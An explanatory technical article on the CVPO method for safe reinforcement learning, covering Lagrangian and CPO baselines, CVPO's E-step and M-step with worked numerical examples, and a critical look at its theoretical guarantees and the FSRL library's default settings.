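# Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) for safe reinforcement learning

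## The problem CVPO addresses: training under a cost limit

Constrained Variational Policy Optimization (CVPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separately measured cost, such as collisions, under a fixed limit. Zuxin Liu, Zhepeng Cen and colleagues introduced it in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, posted in January 2022 and presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Zuxin Liu, Cen, Zhiwei Steven Wu and Ding Zhao were at Carnegie Mellon University, where Zhao leads the Safe AI Lab. Vladislav Isenbaev and Wei Liu were at the self-driving company Nuro, and Bo Li was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

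"Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning" claims that CVPO needs fewer samples than earlier methods, violates the cost limit less often, and trains more stably. It also claims that CVPO's updates carry a guarantee of optimality, meaning that they both respect the limit and maximise reward. To achieve this, CVPO treats the problem as probabilistic inference and splits each update into two steps. It first computes a better and safe distribution over actions, then fits the policy network to it. The claims compare CVPO with an older family of methods, whose problems explain CVPO's design.

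### Reward and cost as separate signals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In CVPO and competing methods, the policy is a neural network. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c, which the agent also receives at every step.

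One of the tasks in the CVPO paper shows why the two signals pull apart. A robot car drives clockwise around a circle and earns more reward the faster it goes and the closer it keeps to the circle's edge. Two parallel boundaries cut across the circle and mark off a safe zone, and the car pays a cost of 1 when it leaves that zone. The most rewarding line therefore runs straight through forbidden ground. Formally, the agent must find the policy that solves

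maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ ε1,

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and ε1 the cost limit. Both totals discount the future: a reward or cost t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.99, a collision a hundred steps away weighs a little over a third as much as a collision now. The limit applies to an expectation, so a policy that meets it can still have bad episodes, provided that better ones balance them.

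Most current methods also train critics, which are networks that evaluate individual actions. For an action a taken in state s, Q_r(s, a) estimates the future reward and Q_c(s, a) estimates the future cost.

A designer who replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty, subtracted from the reward for each violation, doesn't know beforehand how large the penalty should be. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot running in a circle. Robots trained with a penalty weight of 1 incurred very high costs, and those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

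### The Lagrangian method and its oscillation

The Lagrangian method, also called the primal-dual method, adjusts the penalty during training. It replaces the constrained problem with

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − ε1),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost relative to reward. Training then alternates. The algorithm runs the current policy and measures its cost. It changes the policy a little in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c. Then it moves λ by a small step in proportion to the violation: the new λ is the old λ plus K(J_c − ε1), or zero if that sum is negative, where K is a learning rate.

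Solving for the best λ outright, instead of adjusting it in small steps, gives extreme values. With the policy held fixed, J_r and J_c are constants, so the expression is linear in λ. Suppose the cost limit is 25. If the policy's cost is 45, the expression equals J_r − 20λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows, so the minimising λ is infinite. If the cost is 20, the expression equals J_r + 5λ, and the minimising λ is zero. If the cost is exactly 25, every λ is equally good. Liu and colleagues give this jump as the reason the learning rate for λ must be chosen so carefully. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same jump for a λ with an upper cap, and note that it occurs even when the cost estimates are exact. Unlike the CVPO paper, they also distinguish the jump, which is a property of the problem with a fixed policy,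 from the swings in practical training, which can come from λ and the policy changing in response to each other.

A few updates with invented numbers show how. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the policy's current cost is 45, K is 0.02, and λ is 1.0, the weight at which the cost would stay constant. Suppose also that each policy update changes the cost by −25(λ − 1.0), so the cost falls when λ is above 1.0 and rises when λ is below it.

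| Round | Cost before | New λ | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1.40 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 1.60 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1.15 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 0.73 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 10.6 | 0.44 | 24.7 |
| 7 | 24.7 | 0.43 | 38.9 |
| 8 | 38.9 | 0.71 | 46.2 |

In round 2 the cost has dropped from 45 to 35, but λ keeps rising because 35 is still over the limit. In round 3 the cost starts below the limit, but λ is still far above 1.0, so the policy keeps getting more cautious until its cost reaches 3.75 and it is giving up reward unnecessarily. Meanwhile λ falls below 1.0, and by round 8 the policy is violating the limit as badly as at the start, so with these numbers the cycle never settles.

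Real training runs show the same lag. In one run that Achiam and colleagues report, a Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. In their simplest tasks, starting with a very high λ of 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could cut the reward substantially.

### Two remedies and their shortcomings

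Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the swings to the update rule for λ. The rule adds up past violations, so λ keeps growing as long as the cost exceeds the limit, however fast the cost is falling. Control engineers call this integral control. When badly tuned, it typically makes the two quantities oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, and the paper's plots of cost and λ show this pattern. A larger learning rate shrinks the swings, but in one task it also made λ jump between extremes and left the agent with less reward.

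Their remedy borrows the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a workhorse of industrial control. It sets

λ = K_P × (current violation) + K_I × (running sum of violations) + K_D × (latest rise in cost),

with negative values cut off at zero. The proportional term makes λ respond at once to the present violation and drop as soon as the violation shrinks. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before it reaches the limit. In the invented example, a proportional term with K_P = 0.02 takes the cost from 45 through 25, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 27.5, after which it settles near the limit. In the four simulated robot tasks for which Stooke and colleagues compared settings, proportional control reduced total violations during training across a wide range of learning rates.

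It is less clear how widely PID control helps. In *Saute RL* (2022), it performed no better than a plain Lagrangian method, even after significant tuning. In *LOCU* (2026), which tests it with several constraints at once, it tracked the limits steadily only within a narrow range of settings. Researchers are still designing new controllers for λ, as in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), so the problem that CVPO set out to avoid in 2022 remains.

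Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PID control steadies λ, and they use it in their own off-policy baselines. They object that primal-dual methods, even with PID control, offer little assurance that the final policy or the policies during training will be safe. For the final policy, this objection is too strong as it stands, because earlier work had proved that plain Lagrangian methods converge to policies within the limit under certain assumptions. But those proofs need λ to change more slowly than the policy, and Stooke and colleagues observe that this may mean many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect, so the objection holds for policies during training. Liu and colleagues add that a penalty whose weight keeps changing makes the policy update itself hard to optimise.

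The other remedy is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017. At every update, CPO looks for the policy with the best predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and stay close to the old policy. It does this without a running multiplier, which could lag behind. CPO measures closeness by KL divergence, which is the average, over actions drawn from one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between that distribution's probabilities and the other's. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new one splits them 90 to 10, the divergence of new from old is about 0.37. The set of policies within a chosen divergence of the old one is called the trust region, and predictions based on the old policy's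 data are reasonably reliable only inside it.

For a neural network with thousands of parameters, this problem takes too much computation to solve exactly. CPO therefore replaces the reward and the cost with linear approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It solves this simplified problem, computing new multipliers for each update, and then shortens the step if sampled data suggest that it breaks a condition. If no step in the trust region satisfies the approximate cost condition, that update only reduces cost, without regard to reward. There is a bound on how far an exact update can exceed the cost limit, but it grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so it allows large violations.

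In the original experiments, CPO held the limit better than a Lagrangian baseline. Two years later, Ray, Achiam and Amodei found the reverse in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which compared the methods on the 18 constrained tasks of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite in which simulated robots navigate among hazards. They scored each method against an agent that ignored cost. CPO's violation was 59 percent of that agent's, while two Lagrangian methods stayed below 3 percent. But the Lagrangian agents earned only 24 and 33 percent of the unconstrained agent's return, against CPO's 78 percent. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to its approximation errors. However, they left out a learned failure predictor that the original version used as a safety margin, and they ran each task with only three random seeds, so the comparison is not quite a fair retest.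 Still, the reversal is hard to dismiss as a rival's result, because Achiam co-wrote both papers. Liu and colleagues concluded from CPO's failure that a constrained update should avoid approximating the problem in the space of network parameters.

### Why stored data matters

Their remaining criticism of CPO is that it is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from experience the current policy has just gathered and needs a new batch after every update. Stooke and colleagues built their version of PID control on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is also on-policy. An off-policy method keeps past transitions (state, action, next state, reward and cost) in a replay buffer and samples from them repeatedly, even those produced by earlier policies.

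In ordinary reinforcement learning, needing more data mostly means more computing time. Under a cost limit, it also makes training less safe, because the agent incurs cost while collecting data. In the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, the simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit in every episode would still commit 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Ray and colleagues also point out that an agent without a replay buffer must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Liu and colleagues therefore define sample efficiency by how many interactions and how many violations occur before an agent reaches a given reward.

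The Lagrangian method can use a replay buffer, but *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* predicts problems with this approach. The method needs an accurate estimate of the current policy's cost, and old data describe other policies. Off-policy versions also usually train the policy network by passing gradients back through both the reward and cost critics, and λ multiplies the cost critic's errors. CVPO instead uses the critics to construct an intermediate action distribution and trains the policy network to imitate it, so no gradient has to pass through the critics.

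## The E-step: computing a better action distribution within the limit

Each CVPO update begins with the E-step, which computes this intermediate distribution, called the variational distribution, q. For each state in a batch of stored data, q assigns a probability to every action under consideration. The E-step looks for the q that has the highest expected reward while meeting the cost limit and staying close to the current policy. Its name comes from expectation-maximisation (EM), a statistical procedure that alternates between improving an intermediate distribution and improving a model's parameters.

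### Reinforcement learning as inference

EM maximises a probability, so CVPO first has to express reward as one. It does this with an imaginary event, O = 1, which means that a trajectory τ (the sequence of states and actions in an episode) was optimal. The likelihood of the event grows exponentially with the trajectory's discounted reward:

p(O = 1 | τ) ∝ exp(Σ γ^t r_t / α),

where α sets the scale. With α = 10, a trajectory that earns 20 is about 2.7 times as likely to count as optimal as one that earns 10. Learning then means finding a policy π under which optimality is likely.

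The logarithm of that probability, log p_π(O = 1), contains an average over all possible trajectories, which makes it hard to maximise directly. CVPO therefore maximises a lower bound on it. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. (The average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose natural logarithm is 1.61, while the logarithms of 1 and 9 average 1.10.) For any distribution q over trajectories, after multiplying by α and dropping a constant,

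α log p_π(O = 1) ≥ E_q[Σ γ^t r_t] − α KL(q ‖ p_π).

The right-hand side increases with the expected return under q and decreases as q diverges from the policy π. Trajectories under q and π share the same transition probabilities, so these cancel in the KL term, leaving the divergence between the action distributions q(·|s) and π(·|s) in the states visited. The E-step raises the bound by changing q, and the M-step by changing π.

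CVPO adds safety to this construction only by restricting q to action distributions whose expected discounted cost is below ε1. The bound remains valid because Jensen's inequality holds for every q. But if the most rewarding behaviour is unsafe, no permitted q can match it, so the bound stays loose.

Unlike CVPO, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) treats safety as an event, as well as optimality. It adds a second yes-or-no variable at each time step to record whether the agent satisfied the constraints, then infers which trajectories are likely given both optimality and constraint satisfaction. Its formula for the probability of satisfaction, 1 − exp(cost), is negative for any positive cost, so it can't be right as written. But the term cancels later in the derivation, because the agent never observes costs and learns the constraints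 from an expert's demonstrations. The method still updates λ by gradient steps, so the extra variable does not by itself remove the Lagrangian method's changing multiplier.

### MPO and the claim to be first

CVPO takes most of its inference approach from MPO, a method for problems without a cost limit. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MPO in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018). MPO uses the same optimality event as CVPO and essentially the same bound, and its E-step maximises expected reward within a KL limit. CVPO adds the cost constraint and its multiplier λ. When the constraint has no effect, λ is zero and CVPO's E-step reduces to MPO's.

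Liu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to formulate safe reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. In the closest earlier work, *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues combined MPO with a learned multiplier to minimise a cost, such as a robot's power use, subject to a minimum reward. MPO's two steps optimised a weighted combination of the reward and cost critics, while gradient descent adjusted the weight. However, the paper presented this as Lagrangian relaxation and noted that any off-policy optimiser could replace MPO. The claim by Liu and colleagues therefore holds in a narrow form, because CVPO appears to be the first method to put the cost limit inside the inference step. But Bohez and colleagues had used an inference-based method to train constrained agents three years earlier.

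Experiments by Bohez and colleagues also show that MPO alone does not prevent oscillation. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at at least 0.5 metres per second using as little power as possible. With a single λ, the robot alternated between walking too slowly and walking too fast, which used a lot of power, although training eventually converged. With a separate λ for each state, predicted by a neural network, the robot tracked the target speed more closely. CVPO uses a single λ for the whole batch but computes it differently.

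### The constrained problem and its solution

Given the old policy π and its critics, the E-step chooses q to

maximise E_s[Σ_a q(a|s) Q_r(s, a)]

subject to

- E_s[Σ_a q(a|s) Q_c(s, a)] ≤ ε1 (the cost limit),
- E_s[KL(q(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))] ≤ ε2 (the trust region),
- Σ_a q(a|s) = 1 in every state.

Here E_s averages over states. The hard limit ε2 replaces the penalty α KL from the bound, because a good value of α would depend on the scale of the rewards.

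The critics' values are fixed at this stage, so expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities in q, which makes them linear in q. The KL divergence is convex in q, so the problem is convex and a solver cannot get stuck in an inferior local optimum. This is why CVPO represents q as a list of probabilities. If q were a neural network, its probabilities would depend on the network's parameters in a complicated way, and the E-step would need approximations like those in CPO.

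To solve the problem, Liu and colleagues attach a multiplier to each constraint: λ to the cost limit, η to the trust region and κ to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, the derivative of the resulting expression with respect to each q(a|s) is zero:

Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a) − η log(q(a|s)/π(a|s)) − η − κ = 0.

Solving for q gives

q*(a|s) = π(a|s) exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/η) / Z(s),

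where Z(s) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The new distribution is the old policy with its probabilities reweighted. Actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost gain probability, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The temperature η controls how strongly q favours the better actions. A high η leaves q close to the old policy, and an η near zero puts almost all the probability on the best-scoring action.

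Only λ and η are still unknown. Substituting q* back into the expression gives the dual function

g(η, λ) = λε1 + ηε2 + η E_s[log E_{a∼π} exp((Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a))/η)],

which the algorithm minimises over non-negative η and λ. This shrinks the problem a great deal. With 300 states, the batch size in the CVPO paper, and 16 candidate actions in each, q consists of 4,800 probabilities, but the dual has just two variables.

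### A worked example

In an example with one state and three actions, the old policy chooses each action with equal probability. With a cost limit of ε1 = 3 and a trust region of ε2 = 0.0589, the solution is λ = 1 and η = 5.77.

| Action | Q_r | Q_c | Old probability | Q_r − λQ_c | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 1/3 | 6 | 1/2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/4 |

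Dividing the scores 2, 6 and 2 by 5.77 and exponentiating gives weights of about 1.41, 2.83 and 1.41, so B becomes twice as likely as A or C. Expected cost falls from 3.33 to exactly 3, and expected reward rises from 6.67 to 7. The KL divergence between the new and old distributions is 0.0589, so q reaches both the cost and KL limits. The dual function at this point is 3 + 0.34 + 3.66 = 7, the same as the expected reward. Since the dual value is an upper bound on the expected reward of every permitted distribution, none can do better than q.

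MPO's E-step, with the same trust region and no cost limit, would move probability towards A, the action with the highest reward. The result would be roughly (0.45, 0.36, 0.19), with a reward of 7.79 and a cost of 4.34. The cost limit therefore lowers the predicted reward by about 0.8.

### When a solution exists and when it is unique

The old policy in the example breaks the limit, but the E-step can still find a safe q because the trust region contains safe distributions. The lowest cost any distribution in that region can reach is about 2.2, so a limit of 3 is attainable but a limit of 2 is not. Slater's condition requires that some distribution strictly inside the trust region meet the cost limit. Under this condition, by Theorem 1 of the CVPO paper, the minimum of the dual equals the maximum of the original problem, so the formula for q* gives a distribution that is both optimal and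 within the limit. If no distribution in the trust region meets the limit, λ grows towards infinity and q simply avoids cost. Liu and colleagues expect this to happen rarely in practice if ε2 is large and the M-step moves the policy much less than ε2 would allow.

The dual function is always convex. Theorem 2 states that it is strictly convex, and so has a single minimum, if neither critic is constant across actions, Q_r is not a multiple of Q_c, and λ is finite.

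The condition on multiples is slightly too weak. The proof depends only on differences between actions, so it also fails when Q_r equals a multiple of Q_c plus a constant. For example, if the costs stay at (8, 2, 0) and the rewards become (11, 5, 3), each reward is the corresponding cost plus 3. These rewards are not a multiple of the costs, so they satisfy the theorem's condition. But the distributions (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) both lie in the trust region, and both have an expected cost of 3 and an expected reward of 6, the highest any permitted distribution can reach. The error matters little because tied solutions are still optimal, as Liu and colleagues point out, and in a batch of many states a tie would require the same multiple in every state.

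### What remains of the Lagrangian method

CVPO still has a Lagrange multiplier, λ. When the policy is held fixed, the best λ jumps between zero and infinity. The E-step avoids this because each value of λ has its own best q, so the expected cost changes smoothly with λ. In the worked example, with η held at 5.77, the expected cost of q is 4.81 at λ = 0, 3 at λ = 1 and 1.81 at λ = 2. A solver can therefore find the λ that meets the limit before the policy network changes. Liu and colleagues solve for λ afresh on each batch, using the standard optimisation routine SLSQP, so past violations do not accumulate in λ.

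FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, implements this step differently. It carries λ and η over from one batch to the next, and by default each update moves them by a single gradient step. With the default learning rate of 0.02, λ takes roughly 50 updates to rise from 0 to 1. The gradient still comes from the E-step's dual function, but λ can again lag behind the policy. Results from FSRL's default settings therefore reflect a weaker version of the E-step than the paper's.

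The formula for q* also predates CVPO. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) derived it for the FOCOPS method, with the same two limits on cost and KL divergence. That version uses advantages, which are critic values minus the state's average value, but the subtracted averages cancel when dividing by Z(s), so the distribution is the same.

FOCOPS, by Zhang and colleagues, first solves the problem over all possible policies and then fits a network to the answer. *CSPO* (2026) describes the method in the same way. In an appendix comparing CVPO with FOCOPS, Liu and colleagues mistakenly list as one difference that FOCOPS optimises a parametric policy, which would make an exact solution difficult. MPO also solves first and fits a network afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes MPO's M-step as projecting q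 back onto the policies that a network can represent.

The methods differ mainly in how they set the multipliers. Zhang and colleagues also wrote down the dual function but judged it impractical to solve, because Z(s) requires a sum or integral over all actions. They chose a fixed temperature by trial and error and adjusted the cost multiplier by gradient steps on the measured cost, much as the Lagrangian method does. CVPO estimates the integral from sampled actions and solves for both multipliers. It also learns off-policy, while FOCOPS is on-policy. The FOCOPS theorem assumes that the current policy already meets the limit, whereas CVPO's requires only that some nearby distribution does.

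### The approximations behind the solution

The E-step's solution is exact for its inputs, but several of those inputs are approximate. When actions are continuous, such as motor forces, CVPO samples K actions in each state and spreads q over only those. FSRL draws 16 from the old policy by default. Drawing more samples takes more computation but no more interaction with the environment, because a critic can score actions that the agent never took. The sample may still miss the best action, in which case that action has zero probability under q.

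The states come from the replay buffer. In the paper's formulation, E_s averages over the states that q would visit, but these would change with q, and the problem would no longer be convex. Using stored states keeps the state distribution fixed, though it then reflects the behavior of older policies.

A more serious approximation is that the critics evaluate the old policy. Q_c(s, a) estimates the cost of taking action a once and then following the old policy, so the E-step does not measure the cost of following q throughout. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call their own E-step "partial" for this reason. Suppose each action has some chance of incurring a cost of 1 and no effect on later states, with γ = 0.99. An old policy with a 5 percent chance per step has a discounted cost of 5. A q with a 10 percent chance would have a discounted cost of 10 if the agent kept following it, but the E-step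 predicts 0.10 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05. CPO and FOCOPS multiply the predicted change of 0.05 by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, and so get the correct total of 10.

The same error can make a safe q look unsafe. If the old policy's chance is 10 percent and the cost limit is 6, a q with a 5 percent chance would have a long-run cost of only 5, but the E-step predicts 9.95. Since 9.9 of that is the old policy's future cost, every q appears to break the limit, however wide the trust region is. Liu and colleagues state Slater's condition in terms of q's own long-run cost, so in this example the condition can hold even though the E-step's problem has no solution. Theorem 1 applies only if the condition holds for the costs the critics predict. The gap narrows as the policy settles, because the prediction is exact when q equals the old policy.

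Finally, the cost limit needs converting. Experiments set a limit ε_T on the total cost of an episode of T steps, but Q_c estimates discounted cost. Liu and colleagues use

ε1 = ε_T (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)),

which turns a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode into about 2.5 when γ = 0.99. The formula assumes that violations are equally likely at every step. Measured from the start of an episode, 25 violations in the first 25 steps have a discounted cost of about 22, while 25 in the last 25 steps count for almost nothing. Averaging over states from the whole episode removes much of this distortion, because late violations lie just ahead of many of the sampled states. Under that average, the 25 late violations come to about 2.5, as intended, but the 25 early ones come to only about 0.3. An agent that incurs most of its cost at the start of an episode could therefore exceed the episode limit while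 appearing safe to the E-step.

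## The M-step: fitting the policy, and what the proofs guarantee

The E-step produces probabilities q only for the sampled actions in one batch of states. The agent will meet other states, so in the M-step CVPO trains the policy network to reproduce q and relies on the network to generalise to them.

### Fitting the network to q

The M-step chooses the network's parameters θ to

maximise E_s[Σ_a q(a|s) log π_θ(a|s)]

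subject to E_s[KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s))] ≤ ε.

The M-step fits the policy by weighted maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood adjusts a model to give high probability to a set of examples. Here the examples are the sampled actions, and q sets how much each one counts.

The KL limit usually stops the network well short of q. In the E-step's worked example, the old policy gave actions A, B and C a third each, and q raised B to a half. With ε = 0.001, the M-step can raise B only to about 0.354. The new policy's expected cost is then 3.29, barely below the old policy's 3.33 and still above the cost limit of 3, which q meets exactly. The M-step has no cost constraint, so the new policy can exceed the cost limit even when q satisfies it.

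The network may also be unable to represent q. CVPO uses a Gaussian policy, so the network outputs a mean action and a covariance (the spread around the mean) for each state. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead and q puts half its weight on steering left and half on steering right. The best-fitting Gaussian has its mean in the middle, so its most likely action is to drive into the obstacle. By default, FSRL takes the mean action at every step when it evaluates a trained agent.

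*Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) presents a later method that uses the same two steps and addresses the missing cost constraint. The method treats q as a target and plans the policy's path towards it so that the policy keeps meeting the cost limit on the way.

### Where the KL limit comes from

In the inference formulation, the limit comes from a prior, a probability distribution that makes some parameters more likely than others before any fitting. Liu and colleagues follow MPO in using a Gaussian prior centred on the old parameters. Its shape depends on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the policy's action probabilities. Near the old parameters, the logarithm of this prior behaves like a penalty on KL(π_old ‖ π_θ). The MPO and CVPO papers both give the prior's covariance as a multiple of the Fisher matrix, but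 the derivation needs the inverse. This error is harmless because the algorithm uses the KL divergence directly. Liu and colleagues then replace the penalty with a hard limit, as in the E-step.

For a Gaussian policy, the divergence splits into one part from moving the mean and another from changing the covariance. CVPO limits the mean part to 0.001 and the covariance part to 0.0001. In one dimension, this lets each update move the mean by up to about 4.5 percent of a standard deviation and change the standard deviation by up to about 1 percent. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had found that separate limits gave better results. With separate limits, the policy can shift quickly towards better actions while staying random enough to keep exploring.

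CVPO enforces both limits by updating two further multipliers with gradient steps, β_μ for the mean and β_Σ for the covariance. Each multiplier rises when its part of the divergence exceeds its limit and falls otherwise. CVPO therefore still alternates between updating the policy and updating multipliers, which Liu and colleagues criticise in Lagrangian methods. This matters less here because CVPO can calculate the divergence from the outputs of the old and new networks, whereas a Lagrangian method must estimate the policy's cost from experience.

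These multipliers can still adjust too slowly. Suppose q's mean lies 0.45 standard deviations from the old policy's mean, about the most that the paper's E-step limit of 0.1 allows if the spread stays the same. Holding the policy to its 4.5 percent limit would take a β_μ of about 9. With the paper's learning rate of 1, β_μ grows by at most about 0.1 per gradient step, and each M-step has only six steps. Early in training, the policy can therefore exceed its limit unless the small number of gradient steps happens to prevent it.

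### One full training iteration

With the settings in the CVPO paper, an iteration runs as follows.

1. The agent follows the current policy for 20 episodes, and CVPO adds every transition to the replay buffer.
2. CVPO samples a batch of 300 transitions from the buffer.
3. It updates both critics. For the cost critic, it moves Q_c(s, a) towards c + γQ′_c(s′, a′), which is the recorded cost plus the discounted prediction for the next state s′ and an action a′ drawn from the policy. The prediction Q′_c comes from a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the target from shifting abruptly. The reward critic learns in the same way.
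4. CVPO samples 32 actions for each of the 300 states, and the critics score all 9,600.
5. It solves the dual problem for λ and η, then computes q.
6. It takes six gradient steps on the M-step objective, updating β_μ, β_Σ and the policy network at each.
7. It moves each target network 0.5 percent of the way towards the current network.

CVPO also keeps a target copy of the policy network. This copy supplies the covariance while the current network supplies the mean, which makes the policy less likely to collapse onto a few actions too early. Steps 4 and 5 make the method slow, and Liu and colleagues ran the solver on a CPU rather than a GPU.

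The default settings in FSRL differ from the paper's in ways that affect the guarantees.

| Setting | CVPO paper | FSRL default |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sampled per state | 32 | 16 |
| E-step KL limit, ε2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| M-step KL limit, mean | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| M-step KL limit, covariance | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Gradient steps per M-step | 6 | 1 |
| Discount factor, γ | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Units in each of two hidden layers | 256 | 128 |

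### Training without the KL limit

To test whether the M-step's KL limit matters, Liu and colleagues trained CVPO without it. On Car-Button, where a robot car must reach goal buttons among fixed and moving obstacles, the agent broke the cost limit. On Car-Circle, the circle-driving task, and Point-Goal, where a simpler robot must reach goals among fixed obstacles, it earned less reward. Liu and colleagues say this happens because the network overfits to the best actions in the current batch and stops exploring. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also reported that a KL limit in MPO's M-step greatly increased stability. Because the CVPO experiment removed the limit altogether, it supports having one but gives no evidence for the particular values in the table or for separating the mean from the covariance.

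### Proposition 1: the lower bound on optimality

The CVPO paper proves four propositions about the two steps together. By Proposition 1, the lower bound from the inference formulation never falls from one iteration to the next if Slater's condition holds at successive policies. This bound is the expected return under q minus α times the divergence between q and the policy. The E-step finds the best q for the current policy and the M-step finds the best policy for that q, so neither step can lower the bound.

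Liu and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of "monotonic reward improvement", which is too strong. If the return under q drops from 20 to 19.5 while the divergence penalty drops from 2 to 1, the bound rises from 18 to 18.5. This is also only the return under q, and the policy's own return may be lower.

CVPO's hard KL limits weaken the result further. Replacing the E-step's penalty with a hard limit amounts to choosing a new α, equal to η, for every batch, so no single bound is guaranteed to keep rising throughout training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues made a narrower claim for MPO, proving steady improvement only for a variant with sufficiently small gradient steps and a uniform prior over the parameters.

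### Proposition 2: the cost after an update

Proposition 2 limits how unsafe the policy can become in one update. If the old policy meets the cost limit and the new one stays within the M-step's KL limit, then

J_c(π_new) ≤ ε1 + [(1 − γ) + γ√(2ε)] δ / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage, which measures how much worse its actions are than the old policy's.

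With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by about 543δ. Suppose that in every state the agent can take a shortcut that costs 1 or a safe route that costs nothing, and that its choice has no effect on later states. The old policy takes the shortcut 5 percent of the time, which gives a discounted cost of 5, exactly at the limit. An M-step with ε = 0.001 could raise this to 6 percent. Then δ is 0.01 and the true cost is 6, one above the limit, while the bound allows an excess of 5.4. With a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once δ is above about 0.18.

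Proposition 2 also has little to do with what is distinctive in CVPO, because q does not appear in it. The bound holds for any policy within ε of a safe one, even if the E-step produced a random q. It resembles the bound for CPO but adds the term (1 − γ)δ/(1 − γ)², because CVPO's policy update has no cost constraint. This term accounts for 100δ of the 543δ. The bound also cannot be applied repeatedly, because each application needs a starting policy that meets the limit.

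### Propositions 3 and 4: recovering from bad fits

Proposition 3 guarantees that if the current policy meets the cost limit and ε is smaller than ε2, the next E-step will have a safe and optimal q, however badly the network fitted the previous q in the M-step. The M-step keeps the new policy within ε of the current one, so the current policy lies strictly inside the next trust region. Since the current policy is also safe, Slater's condition holds. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* limits its own M-step for the same reason, to keep the old policy inside the next trust region.

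This guarantee applies to q, but the agent collects data with the policy network. After a bad fit, the network can violate the cost limit and keep violating it while small M-steps bring it back within the limit.

The guarantee can fail even for q, because the critics predict the cost of following q for only one action, and this can make every q look unsafe. In the shortcut example, once the policy has moved from 5 to 6 percent, even a q that never takes the shortcut has a predicted cost of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94, above the limit of 5. The E-step then drops the shortcut entirely, although going back to 5 percent would be safe. The policy still moves in a safe direction, but q loses more reward than necessary and is not the optimal solution that Proposition 3 guarantees.

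Proposition 4 extends the guarantee to two bad fits in a row, for Gaussian policies with a small ε below ε2/8. KL divergences do not add up like distances, so two updates of at most ε each can leave the policy more than 2ε from where it started. Liu and colleagues use an inequality from *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (2021) to limit the total divergence to about 8ε. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* that the exact worst case is about 4ε, so an ε just under ε2/4 is enough.

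The paper's settings easily satisfy this condition, since the two M-step limits add up to 0.0011 and ε2/8 is 0.0125. Applying the formula by Xiao and colleagues repeatedly suggests that these settings could tolerate eight bad fits in a row. FSRL's default M-step limits are looser and add up to 0.0055, which is below ε2 and so satisfies Proposition 3, but is above both ε2/8 (0.0025) and ε2/4 (0.005).

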